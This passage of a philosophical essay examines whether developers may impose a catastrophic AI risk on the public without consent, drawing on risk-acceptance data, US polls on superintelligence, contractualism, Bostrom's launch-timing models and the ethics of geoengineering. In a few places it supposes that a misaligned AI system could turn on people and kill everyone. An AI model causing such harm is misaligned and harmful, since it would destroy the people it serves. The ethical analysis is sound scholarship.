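If we cannot ask everyone which risks they would accept, we may be able to infer the answer from the risks they already take. The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried this in a 1969 article in *Science*. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure from various activities with the economic benefits of those activities. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, than from involuntary ones that bring similar benefits, such as living with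 electricity generation.

If Starr's ratio holds, it weakens the comparison with surgery. It suggests that someone who would accept a 5% risk of dying in surgery would accept an imposed risk of only about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, for the same benefits.

Starr's thousandfold figure is not well established. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen re-examined his data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how he had handled the data. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed people about 30 activities and technologies, and found that people also wanted stricter standards for dangers that were unfamiliar or outside their control. Involuntary risks often have these features too, so it is hard to tell how much of the thousandfold difference comes from the lack of choice. Many respondents also thought that existing risks were too high, whereas Starr had assumed that people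 accept the risks they live with.

Wong adds that this method assumes people's values stay the same over time and carry over from markets to politics. It could also let experts decide for everyone else while claiming that the public has already agreed.

People's use of AI can be an unreliable sign that they accept the technology. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 46% of the American adults surveyed used AI tools at least once a week. Even among daily users, only 39% supported developing advanced AI without restrictions.

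Starr's distinction also doesn't separate AI from the background risks. Hardly anyone chose to live under the threat of nuclear war, so for most people that risk is as involuntary as a risk from AI would be. If involuntary risks count a thousand times more than voluntary ones, that multiplies both sides of the competing-risks comparison by the same factor and doesn't change the verdict. His finding supports treating AI differently from surgery, but it doesn't support preferring the background risks.

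### Asking the public

Häggström's 2025 paper calls for democratically legitimate collective consent. He doesn't want to give every person a veto, which he accepts would amount to a ban. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed, and he thought neither condition was met. In 2026 he asked more specifically for the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population". He thinks developers need democratic consent even if they avoid a catastrophe, because success would transform work and the rest of society.

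The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, made a similar demand in October 2025 in its Statement on Superintelligence, which has since gathered 134,015 signatures. The first signatories listed by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, include Stuart Russell, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes the statement as a call for a ban until the technology is safe, which leaves out the condition of public support.

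The first condition limits the risk from AI. The second would still apply if every scientist agreed that the risk was tiny, so it is closer to requiring consent. The statement doesn't say which public must agree or how large a majority would count as strong. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that developers had never asked humanity for permission and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." The institute's poll, however, covered 2,000 adults in the United States.

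Bryson Gillette ran that poll by text message and through an online panel from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The pollster described "superhuman AI" as far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. It then asked how such AI should be developed. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted it either never developed or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

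The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes people who were unsure and roughly one in ten who would have left development to normal business processes. The description may also have worried people because it included the claim that superhuman AI could follow within months or weeks of AI that matched human experts.

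Other organisations have polled Americans since then. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Public First for Politico. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC survey. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes questions about safety standards and threats to human survival.

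| Poll | Who was asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | Never, 30%; only once shown to be safe and controllable, 34%; through normal business or as quickly as possible, 16% |
| Politico, September 2026, in Blaze Media | 2,064 US adults, online | Should AI development pause to reduce risks, or continue? | Pause, 48%; continue, 31%; don't know, 22% |
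| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Americans | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? Should AI companies face independent safety standards? | Concerned, 73%; support standards, 86% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast, 64%; about right, 27%; too slow, 8% |

The table paraphrases the questions. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another poll, in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

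These results make it very hard to claim that Americans have agreed to the risk, but they don't show that people would refuse it whatever the terms. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. The answers in the table don't show how many people would accept a 5% risk from AI in order to reduce other risks from 10% to 2%. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so a majority of them is weak evidence about the worldwide majority Häggström wants.

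### Whether a majority can agree for everyone

Even an overwhelming vote in favour of taking the risk might not make it permissible. Suppose the people in Foot's Rescue case could vote on whether the driver may run over the woman on the path to reach the five on the beach. The five would outvote her, but killing her would be just as wrong as it was without the vote. If a right protects people from being sacrificed for others, the others can't waive it by voting.

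AI differs from Rescue because everyone would share both the danger and the benefit. Democracies also make many life-and-death decisions without everyone's consent. Few people think every road user must agree to a change in traffic rules, even though it may greatly alter the number of fatal accidents. But such changes usually add only a small risk for each person, and a minority that dislikes them can campaign to reverse them, which would be impossible if AI killed everyone.

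Suppose 60% of people vote to build AI in the running example. Of the 400 million expected deaths from AI, 160 million would be among people who voted against it. If the government decided for their sake not to build AI, expected deaths among its supporters would be 480 million instead of about 331 million. The supporters would then have a serious complaint too, but it would be that the government had denied them protection rather than put them in danger.

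Critics may also say that most voters know too little about AI for their views to count. Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge with a quiz on what AI could already do, marked out of 16. Among people who scored 12 or more, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored 7 or less. But the groups most likely to support unrestricted development included people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert (46%) and people working in AI (52%). People working in AI may know more about the technology, but they also have more to gain from it.

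In medical ethics, agreement based on a serious misunderstanding usually isn't valid consent, but a refusal based on one usually still counts. If a man turns down a safe operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to explain, doctors still may not force it on him. By the same reasoning, developers can try to correct voters' mistakes but can't treat a mistaken refusal as agreement. And if voters approved AI because they believed the risk was much smaller than it was, they wouldn't have consented to the risk they actually faced.

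Parents can agree to a risky operation on a child's behalf, and perhaps they could also cast a vote for each child. But they are supposed to choose what is good for the child, and a seriously ill parent might be tempted to accept a risk that is bad for a healthy six-year-old. Future people can't vote at all. If their missing consent were enough to forbid AI, it would also forbid nuclear power and most climate policies, since these affect them too. Governments can consider future people's interests, but that isn't the same as having their consent.

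### Risks without an author

Nobody consented to the background risks either. Defenders of AI can therefore ask why the lack of consent counts against a 5% risk from AI but not against the 10% risk that people face without it.

Consent is permission that one person gives another, so it doesn't apply to natural dangers such as asteroids. Nobody agrees to have heart disease, but a surgeon still needs the patient's agreement to operate. Similarly, a developer who creates a danger has to justify imposing it, even though natural dangers, however great, wrong nobody.

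The answer is much weaker for dangers people have made. Governments that built nuclear weapons put the whole world at risk without asking anyone outside their borders for consent. Suppose nine of the ten percentage points of background risk come from weapons and engineered pathogens, and AI would reduce those nine points to 1.8. Building AI would then lower the total risk that others impose on people without their consent from 9% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.018, or about 6.7%. Someone who only wants to reduce the risk people face without their consent should therefore favour building it.

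A defender of the consent requirement can reply that each agent needs permission for the risks they impose themselves. A burglar can't excuse his break-in by saying it will prevent two others. The reply is plausible, but it assumes that people are responsible for what they do in a way they aren't for what they fail to prevent. That assumption is the doing/allowing asymmetry, so the demand for consent can't independently support it. Someone who rejects the asymmetry has little reason to accept that developers need permission to build AI but not to leave people facing greater dangers.

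### What consent changes in the running example

Requiring consent can make the size of the background risk irrelevant. In the table, the assumed risk from AI is 5%, and the assumed background risk that remains if AI succeeds is 2%.

| Rule | Background risk of 10% without AI | Background risk of 60% without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rule (*w* = 1) | Build | Build |
| Weighted rule with *w* at 3 | Don't build | Build |
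| A veto for everyone | Don't build if anyone refuses | Don't build if anyone refuses |
| Majority vote | Whatever the majority decides | Whatever the majority decides |

If everyone has a veto, one person can block AI even if its risk is one in a million. At a background risk of 60%, that person could leave everyone else more likely than not to die. Under majority rule, background risk matters only if voters take it into account. They might reject AI that carries a 0.1% risk but would make everyone much safer, or approve AI that carries a 9% risk and would leave everyone in more danger than before. The second possibility is a good reason to require a limit on the risk as well as a vote, as the Statement on Superintelligence does.

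A compromise would let people's agreement reduce the weight on harm done. If everybody freely agreed to the risk, developers would be in much the same position as a surgeon, and there would be little reason to give extra weight to the deaths they caused. If only a share *s* agreed, the extra weight could apply just to deaths among the others. Building would then be permissible if

*a* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)*w*) + (1 − *a*)*c* < *b*.

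With the numbers in the running example, *w* must be below 1 + 0.62/(1 − *s*). If nobody agrees, the limit is 1.62, as before. A deontologist with a *w* of 3 could accept building AI if more than about 69% of people agreed, and one with a *w* of 5 could if more than about 85% did. One refusal among eight billion people would hardly matter, but if a third of humanity refused, the limit would be about 2.9.

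Anyone who believes in an absolute right to refuse will reject this, because it still lets developers endanger people who have said no if enough others say yes. It also would not help developers much at present. If 16% of people worldwide would let superhuman AI go ahead, as in Bryson Gillette's survey, the limit on *w* would rise only from 1.62 to about 1.74.

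## Justifying the risk to each person without asking

Developers who can't ask eight billion people for permission could still try to justify the risk to each of them. Contractualism is the moral theory most concerned with this kind of justification. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. The theory relies on hypothetical agreement, so developers could meet its standard without a vote if they showed that nobody had a good enough reason to object.

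### Complaints compared one by one

A person can dislike a principle that she cannot reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, her objection fails if every alternative would place a greater burden on somebody else. Contractualists compare these burdens one person at a time and don't add them up, because each person objects on her own behalf and no one bears the combined burden.

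Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A utilitarian would let Ann die if there were enough headaches, but a contractualist would save her however many there were, because no single headache gives anyone a complaint close to hers. A contractualist also can't settle the running example by comparing 400 million expected deaths with 648 million, because both figures are sums across people and no individual has a complaint of either size.

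A complaint against a rule can be about disrespect as well as wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it. If a rule let only a privileged racial minority walk there, someone excluded could reasonably reject it as disrespectful to her, even if the alternative was that nobody could walk there.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

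Comparing complaints is harder when nobody knows who will suffer. Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) argues that many contractualist principles add up harms under another name. The others, she thinks, would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. A delivery company, for example, knows that its vans will eventually kill someone, and that person will have a much stronger complaint than any customer who has to wait for a parcel.

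The philosopher Johann Frick tried to solve this problem in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). In his main example, which Rüger describes, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs |
| 2 | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others |
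| 3 | Saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can identify beforehand |

Ex post contractualists judge by what happens to people in the end. With Vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so these contractualists choose Vaccine 1. Ex ante contractualists, including Frick, judge by each person's prospects beforehand. If a healthy life scores 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0, every child's expected score is 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2.

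Frick reasons that if Ann were the only child, anyone who cared about her would choose Vaccine 2. The same reasoning applies to each of a million children in her position. As Rüger puts it, the doctors could tell each child, whatever happened, that "we did what was in your own best interest". If they chose Vaccine 3, they couldn't say this to the 1,000 children it was certain to fail. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's paper.

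Unlike the driver in Foot's Rescue case, AI developers could use the same defence, because the people they endanger are also the people they might save. They could tell each person that her own prospects are better with AI than without it. If that were true of everyone, nobody would have a complaint, so the extra weight on harm done (*w*) would have nothing to multiply.

However, in Frick's example the virus kills the unlucky children, and the vaccine only fails to save them. A misaligned AI system would itself kill people, as Kamm's ambulance does when it runs over a pedestrian. Anyone who thinks buying the ambulance is wrong, even though it improves everyone's prospects, already rejects the ex ante defence.

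### Whether everyone gains

Bostrom compares average life expectancy with and without superintelligence, but an average can rise while some people lose. The same arithmetic works for one person at a time. If launching AI kills her with probability *x*, it lengthens her expected life when *x* is below

1 − (years left without AI ÷ years left if AI succeeds).

| Years left without AI | Highest risk worth taking if success adds 10 years | If success adds 20 years | If success gives everyone 1,400 years |
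|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56% | 71% | 99% |
| 40 | 20% | 33% | 97% |
| 60 | 14% | 25% | 96% |

At the 5% risk in the running example, success has to lengthen a person's remaining life by about a nineteenth. That is five months for someone with 8 years left and just over three years for someone with 60. A modest medical advance would be enough if it arrived in time. But Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of full general intelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because many treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

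If AI prevented other catastrophes but did nothing about ageing and disease, the defence would fail for almost everyone now alive. Suppose the probabilities in the running example cover a century and the background risk builds up evenly. The AI risk would come all at once, but many people would die of ordinary causes before facing most of the background risk.

| Years left | Chance of dying in a catastrophe without AI | With AI |
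|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| 40 | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| 60 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 80 | 8.1% | 6.5% |

Only people with more than about 60 years left would be more likely to escape a catastrophe with AI than without it. Even they would lose expected years of life, because a catastrophe from AI would kill them immediately instead of decades later. A child with 80 years left could expect to live about 76.7 of them without AI and 75.4 with it. The risk over the whole century would still fall from 10% to 6.9%, but mostly people born later would benefit. Developers therefore can't rely on the reduction in background risk alone and have to claim that AI would also make ordinary lives longer or better.

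Bostrom weights each year of life by its quality, so the prospect of a better life can greatly raise the limit on acceptable risk. If life after success were twice as good, someone with 60 years left who gained another 20 could accept a risk of up to 62.5%, instead of 25%.

Caution lowers the risk of death that a person would accept for a longer life. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although their expected number of years would stay the same. One of his models therefore makes each extra year worth less than the one before. With the middle setting, which he takes from health economics, a person would accept the chance to double her remaining life only if the risk of death was below about 40%. If success adds 20 years, the limit falls from 71% to 60% for someone with 8 years left, and from 25% to 19%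 for someone with 60 years left. These limits are for a typical person, and somebody more cautious could say that most people's willingness to take a bet doesn't put it in her interest.

### Old, sick and poor people

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old and sick people may die before a later launch, and poor or miserable people have less to lose if AI fails and more to gain if it succeeds. He thinks that, other things being equal, these groups should want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable.

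Many people believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that the best timeline is shorter if they are right, since the worse off have more reason to take the gamble and the old and sick among them can't wait for better odds. He says the argument also covers poor countries, because people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. That gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years.

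Bostrom's conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. An 82-year-old with 8 years left has less ahead of her than a child, but she has already had a long life. On what he calls the "full cup" view, it is a misfortune to die before about seventy, and living much longer adds little. A launch could then take a great deal from the young and offer the old hardly anything, so the best timeline would be significantly longer. He rejects this view because old age is now full of illness and loss, which a successful AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they have a stronger claim to more years than a child has to reach adulthood.

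Contractualism also gives the old a strong claim, which can prevail even when everyone else would lose. Suppose a launch has a 30% risk of killing everyone and adds 20 years to each life if it succeeds. Someone with 8 years left can then expect 19.6 years, a gain of 11.6. Someone with 60 left can expect only 56, a loss of 4. A contractualist who compares only each person's prospects would launch even if a billion people were young and only one was old, because the old person would lose more from a refusal than any young person would lose from a launch.

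That is very hard to accept. The young could reply that putting people in danger is worse than failing to help them. If a year they lose counts three times as much as a year the old person fails to gain, their complaint rises to 12 and is narrowly the stronger one. So the doing/allowing asymmetry matters again once anyone's prospects get worse.

Developers have to compare launching now with launching later, as well as with never launching. The principle behind Frick's argument, as Rüger states it, recommends an option only if it is better for every person than every alternative. Suppose five years of safety work would reduce the risk from 30% to 10%. A young person with 60 years left could expect 56 years if developers launched now and 72.5 if they waited. A dying person with only 3 years left could expect 16.1 if they launched now, and would die before the launch if they waited. Neither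 date is best for both people, so the principle recommends neither. But the young person would lose 16.5 years if developers launched now, which is more than the 13.1 the dying person would lose if they waited, so a contractualist should wait. If the same delay reduced the risk only from 5% to 3%, the young person would gain less than two years from it and the dying person would lose almost 19, so the contractualist should launch now.

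### Complaints that good odds may not answer

If the developers lost their gamble, they would have killed people who never agreed to take part. An ex post contractualist thinks those people would have a complaint even if the odds had been excellent.

Rüger argues that ex ante contractualists give ignorance too much importance. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and you must choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, he will kill Zeta, the hostage inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their reinforced glass will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the people inside, lowering each person's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would save Zeta. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected wellbeing is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and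 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so ex ante contractualists would let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make that permissible.

The 5% risk from AI may also reflect only its developers' ignorance, since a system's design may already determine whether it will turn on people by the time it is ready for release. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a third view, on which a complaint is weaker only if the objective risk is lower. If the system was in fact certain to kill everyone, people would have a full-strength complaint against its release. Developers couldn't act on facts they didn't have, but they could look for them. In Rüger's account, Frick permits doctors to give a vaccine without a very expensive test to identify the children it won't help, because there are justifiable limits on what people must spend on finding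 out. Those limits should be very high when the lives of everyone on earth are at stake.

AI differs from the vaccines because everyone would share the same fate. Vaccine 2 is almost certain to leave some children dead while the others benefit. Releasing AI in the running example would most likely kill nobody, and if it did cause a catastrophe, nobody would survive at the victims' expense. This removes part of the ex post objection. Everyone might also die if AI isn't built, so an ex post contractualist can't reject AI merely because people would have terrible complaints in one possible outcome. If he discounts each outcome by its probability, he compares 6.9% with 10% and agrees with the developers.

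In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they live under. That would give people a complaint about the years they spent under threat from AI, even if it never hurt them. They would have the same complaint about nuclear weapons, so the proposal doesn't clearly favour either side.

A shared risk is also worse because it could end humanity. If each of eight billion people faced an independent 0.1% risk of death, about eight million would die, and the rest could mourn them, punish those responsible and carry on. If everyone faced a single shared risk of 0.1%, probably nobody would die, but there would be a 0.1% chance that everyone would. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, so ex ante contractualists who look only at that chance have no grounds to judge the shared risk worse.

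People who care about what happens after their own deaths can object to this. Bostrom notes that an old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but he expects such concerns to roughly cancel out, because young people also love parents who might not live to see a later launch. He acknowledges that people may care about future generations, though his models leave this out. In an online discussion of his paper, one critic said that almost any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive had a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The critic answered that people can care less about future generations than about people alive today without being indifferent to extinction.

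The critic is right about this, and the calculation can include it. Suppose someone has 60 years left, would gain 20 more if AI succeeds, and values humanity's survival as much as another 60 years of her own life. Ignoring background risk, the highest risk she should accept falls from 25% to about 14%. But humanity could also die out without AI. In the running example, its chance of surviving is 90% without AI and 93.1% with it, so someone who cared only about humanity's survival would want developers to go ahead. The objection applies when AI makes extinction more likely overall, as it would at most of the risk levels acceptable under Bostrom's life-expectancy model.

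### A chance that all die, or certain death for some

Footnote 21 of Bostrom's paper led to a sharper dispute. In his simplest model, a launch raises life expectancy if its chance of killing everyone is below about 97%. The footnote says that one could more generally interpret this chance as the expected fraction of the population that dies. A reader on an internet forum pointed out that, if success gives people 1,400 years of life, the model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to certain death for 97% of people and 1,400 years for the remaining 3%.

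The reader thought almost everybody would find it horrible to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the 3% who survived the killing could at least have descendants. Choosing the victims at random, or in whole groups of family and friends, wouldn't make the killing acceptable. So the reader concluded that the gamble is unacceptable too.

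Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out much that matters. He added that killing a random part of the population might be different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences were similar. A lottery would also give people equal chances but extremely unequal outcomes, and some people care about both.

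The reader's main criticism also applies to Bostrom's more cautious models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and later years aren't discounted, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. That is far below 97%, but few people would accept killing a randomly chosen 32% of humanity either.

Bostrom makes a good point about outcomes. The survivors of a lottery would owe their long lives to the people who died, whereas nobody would benefit from the others' deaths if the gamble failed. That may be part of why the lottery seems horrible, but the gamble can still be worse for humanity's future. His distinction between killing and allowing progress is less useful to developers, because on every general account of doing and allowing, they make progress rather than merely allow it. If he needs that distinction to explain why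 the lottery is worse, a critic can use it against the people who launch the system.

In the running example, the corresponding lottery would certainly kill 400 million people. Ex ante contractualists would have to treat it like the 5% gamble, as long as developers picked the victims at random and everyone's prospects were the same. Anyone who would accept the gamble but not the lottery must think something besides each person's prospects matters.

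### Sharing the gains with everyone exposed

Even if everyone faces the same danger, the developers may receive far more of the reward. Bostrom sets aside whether this is fair in his paper on timing. An outsider whose prospects improve slightly could still object, as in the case of the lawn, that the arrangement privileges a few people without good reason.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the danger from superintelligence, so they argue that fairness requires her to receive a proportionate share of the benefits if things go well. They suggest a general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider compensating people for the risks others expose them to, especially when the harm would kill them and they could not be paid afterward. They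 also warn that charging people for the risks of an experiment without rewarding its wider benefits could discourage useful research.

Sharing the wealth could cost the winners very little. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output would pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017. They also think most people should want to agree on sharing before anyone knows who will build superintelligence, because the agreement would insure them against being among the losers.

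For ex ante contractualists, whether the risk is justifiable can depend on how the benefits are shared. If the girl has 65 years left, a 5% risk of death reduces her life expectancy by 3.25 years. If only rich countries received the new treatments, developers couldn't tell her they had acted in her interest.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues, though, that once the odds are good enough to justify a useful but risky practice, ex ante contractualists can't explain why its victims should receive reasonable compensation. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate, so developers would have to pay people beforehand or share the gains afterwards if people survived. Paying beforehand is unrealistic, because even at $1 million per life, developers would owe each of eight billion people $50,000 for a 5% risk.

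That leaves a promise to share the gains, and its value depends on how likely the winners are to keep it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that superintelligence could concentrate wealth and power, and that automated security could let a regime survive without public support. Suppose the girl would gain nothing from AI except promised treatments that would add 20 years to her life. At a 5% risk, AI improves her prospects if the chance that the winners keep the promise is above about 17%. At a 20% risk, that chance has to be above about 81%, so the developers would need to make the promise very hard to break before they launched.

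## When the background risk is also someone's doing

The weighted rule gives extra weight to deaths that developers cause, but not to deaths from background dangers. That seems right if the developers had no part in creating those dangers. But the rule may not suit an agent who helped to create them. A government that owns nuclear weapons, for example, contributes to the risk of nuclear war, so it can hardly treat that risk as it treats the risk of an asteroid strike. The rule also doesn't specify how much people owe to those they haven't endangered.

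### What people owe to those they have not endangered

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people owe strangers far more than they usually think. If you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will muddy your clothes. Singer based this on the principle that if you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do so. He didn't think it mattered how far away the victim was or how many other people could help. He concluded that well-off people should give to famine relief until giving more would hurt them about as much as it helped others.

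If Singer is right, leaving people to face a 10% background risk is a serious wrong whenever somebody could reduce it. But his principle doesn't tell developers to build AI. He counted causing something comparably bad, or doing something wrong in itself, as a comparable sacrifice. In the running example, developers would cause 400 million expected deaths to prevent 648 million, and consequentialists and deontologists disagree about whether that would be wrong in itself.

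Most people accept that you must save the child in the pond but think the duty has limits. Unruh describes the ordinary view as allowing you to go on holiday instead of giving the money to charity. The limit usually depends on how much you would have to sacrifice. You should ruin a pair of shoes to save a stranger, but few people think you must lose both legs.

Special ability can strengthen the duty. If the pond is deep, a strong swimmer has less excuse than a weak one because she risks less and is more likely to succeed. If nobody else can swim, she can't leave the rescue to others. A company with rare expertise in AI is in a similar position. Roles and promises matter too. Unruh notes that failing to save someone is harder to justify if you are their carer or have promised to help. A coastguard crew must go out in weather that would excuse a yacht owner. Governments have accepted a similar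 role towards their citizens, but most companies haven't.

But neither ability nor a public role gives anyone much more freedom to harm people. A company that is unusually good at AI may have a strong duty to help develop vaccines, but it doesn't follow that the company is allowed to build a system that could kill everyone.

### Who made the background risk

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the yearly rate of extinction is *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, they would have had about one chance in a million of lasting that long, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, they would have had one chance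 in ten. The limit is stricter if we count from the emergence of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago.

| Evidence | Yearly risk of natural extinction | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years of survival | Almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| 200,000 years of survival | Probably below 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| 2 million years of survival | Probably below 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% |

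Humanity's record of 200,000 years is evidence of safety, even though only a species that has survived can look back on its history. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested whether this bias would make the record look reassuring however dangerous the world was. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years, and science takes a million years on average to develop. A few lucky species would still develop science before dying out, but typically within about 1,000 years, so they would see only a short record. When the researchers assumed that science arises through a single chance event, correcting for the bias raised their limits by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science takes an almost fixed length of time to develop, which they find implausible.

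These limits apply only to extinction, so a natural disaster that killed most people but left survivors would be consistent with the same record. They also cover only dangers that haven't grown. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention natural diseases as a danger that has grown, because modern technology helps them spread further. They offer no similar reassurance about nuclear war, biological weapons or human-caused climate change, which early humans never faced.

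Suppose the 10% background risk in the running example covers a century and consists entirely of extinction risks. Nature would then account for at most 0.7 of the ten percentage points, and people for the rest. *Extinction of the human species* adds that future technology will probably make even more devastating weapons possible.

Responsibility for the danger of nuclear war is easiest to assign, because a few governments built the weapons and keep them ready. Responsibility for engineered pathogens is more widely spread. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme, but most of the scientists who developed modern genetic methods were trying to understand or cure disease, and the person who misuses those methods may not have been born yet. Billions of people have contributed to climate change, in very unequal amounts. Svoboda (2019), in *The potential for climate engineering with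 stratospheric sulfate aerosol*, points out that the risks of climate change often fall on people who emit little and gain nothing from it.

The same danger can therefore be one agent's doing and something another agent merely allows. Unruh gives the example of a city council that once bought cheap, faulty switches for its railway. If it doesn't replace them and a train kills someone, the council has let its own earlier act do harm. A campaign group that could have pressed the council to replace the switches has only allowed the harm. With nuclear war, a state that has nuclear weapons is like the council, and an AI laboratory that has never worked on weapons is like the campaign group.

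### Starting a flood to stop a fire

Philosophers have considered a similar problem about solar geoengineering, which would cool the earth by reflecting sunlight away. Häggström calls geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to the release of superhuman AI, because it would affect virtually everyone. It might greatly reduce the dangers of global warming, but it might also disrupt rainfall and ruin harvests in places that would otherwise have escaped the worst effects of warming.

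Some scientists ask what could be wrong with deliberately changing the climate to reduce risk when we are already changing it by accident. Morrow (2014), in *Starting a Flood to Stop a Fire?*, replies that moral constraints still apply. Holstein (2015), in *Solar Radiation Management Through an Ethical Lens*, describes Morrow's argument in detail. Morrow considers only "responsible" geoengineering, where we can be highly confident that humanity would face less risk than in any climate we could expect without geoengineering. The running example makes a similar assumption about AI.

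Morrow imagines a wildfire that is about to destroy the edge of a large city. The government can stop it by opening a dam, but the water will destroy a small town. Doing nothing would merely allow the fire to burn the city's houses, while opening the dam would start a new sequence of events that destroys the town. To justify opening it, the government would therefore have to prevent far more damage than it caused. Morrow thinks a government that starts geoengineering is in a similar position, because it endangers some people to protect others. He thinks this makes geoengineering harder to justify than a comparison of total risks would suggest, though large enough benefits could still justify it.

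The obvious reply is that governments and their citizens helped to cause warming. By Morrow's own definition, someone who sustains a harmful sequence does harm, and Holstein observes that present governments sustain the market for fossil fuels with large subsidies. If warming is also their doing, they must choose between two harms they cause. Both harms then get the same extra weight, so the option with less total harm is better.

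Morrow could say that today's governments didn't begin the burning of fossil fuels. Unruh answers that a government can remain the same agent even after everyone in it has changed. If it funded coal power stations fifty years ago and now refuses to limit the damage, it is letting its own past conduct do harm, even if its present emissions are low.

In *Redirecting Threats, the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, and the Special Wrongness*, Patrick Taylor Smith (2014) thinks solar geoengineering is better understood as redirecting a threat, like a bystander turning the trolley. He argues that redirecting a threat requires an especially strong justification, whether past emitters did harm or merely allowed it. That argument is harder to apply to AI, which would create a new danger instead of moving an existing one.

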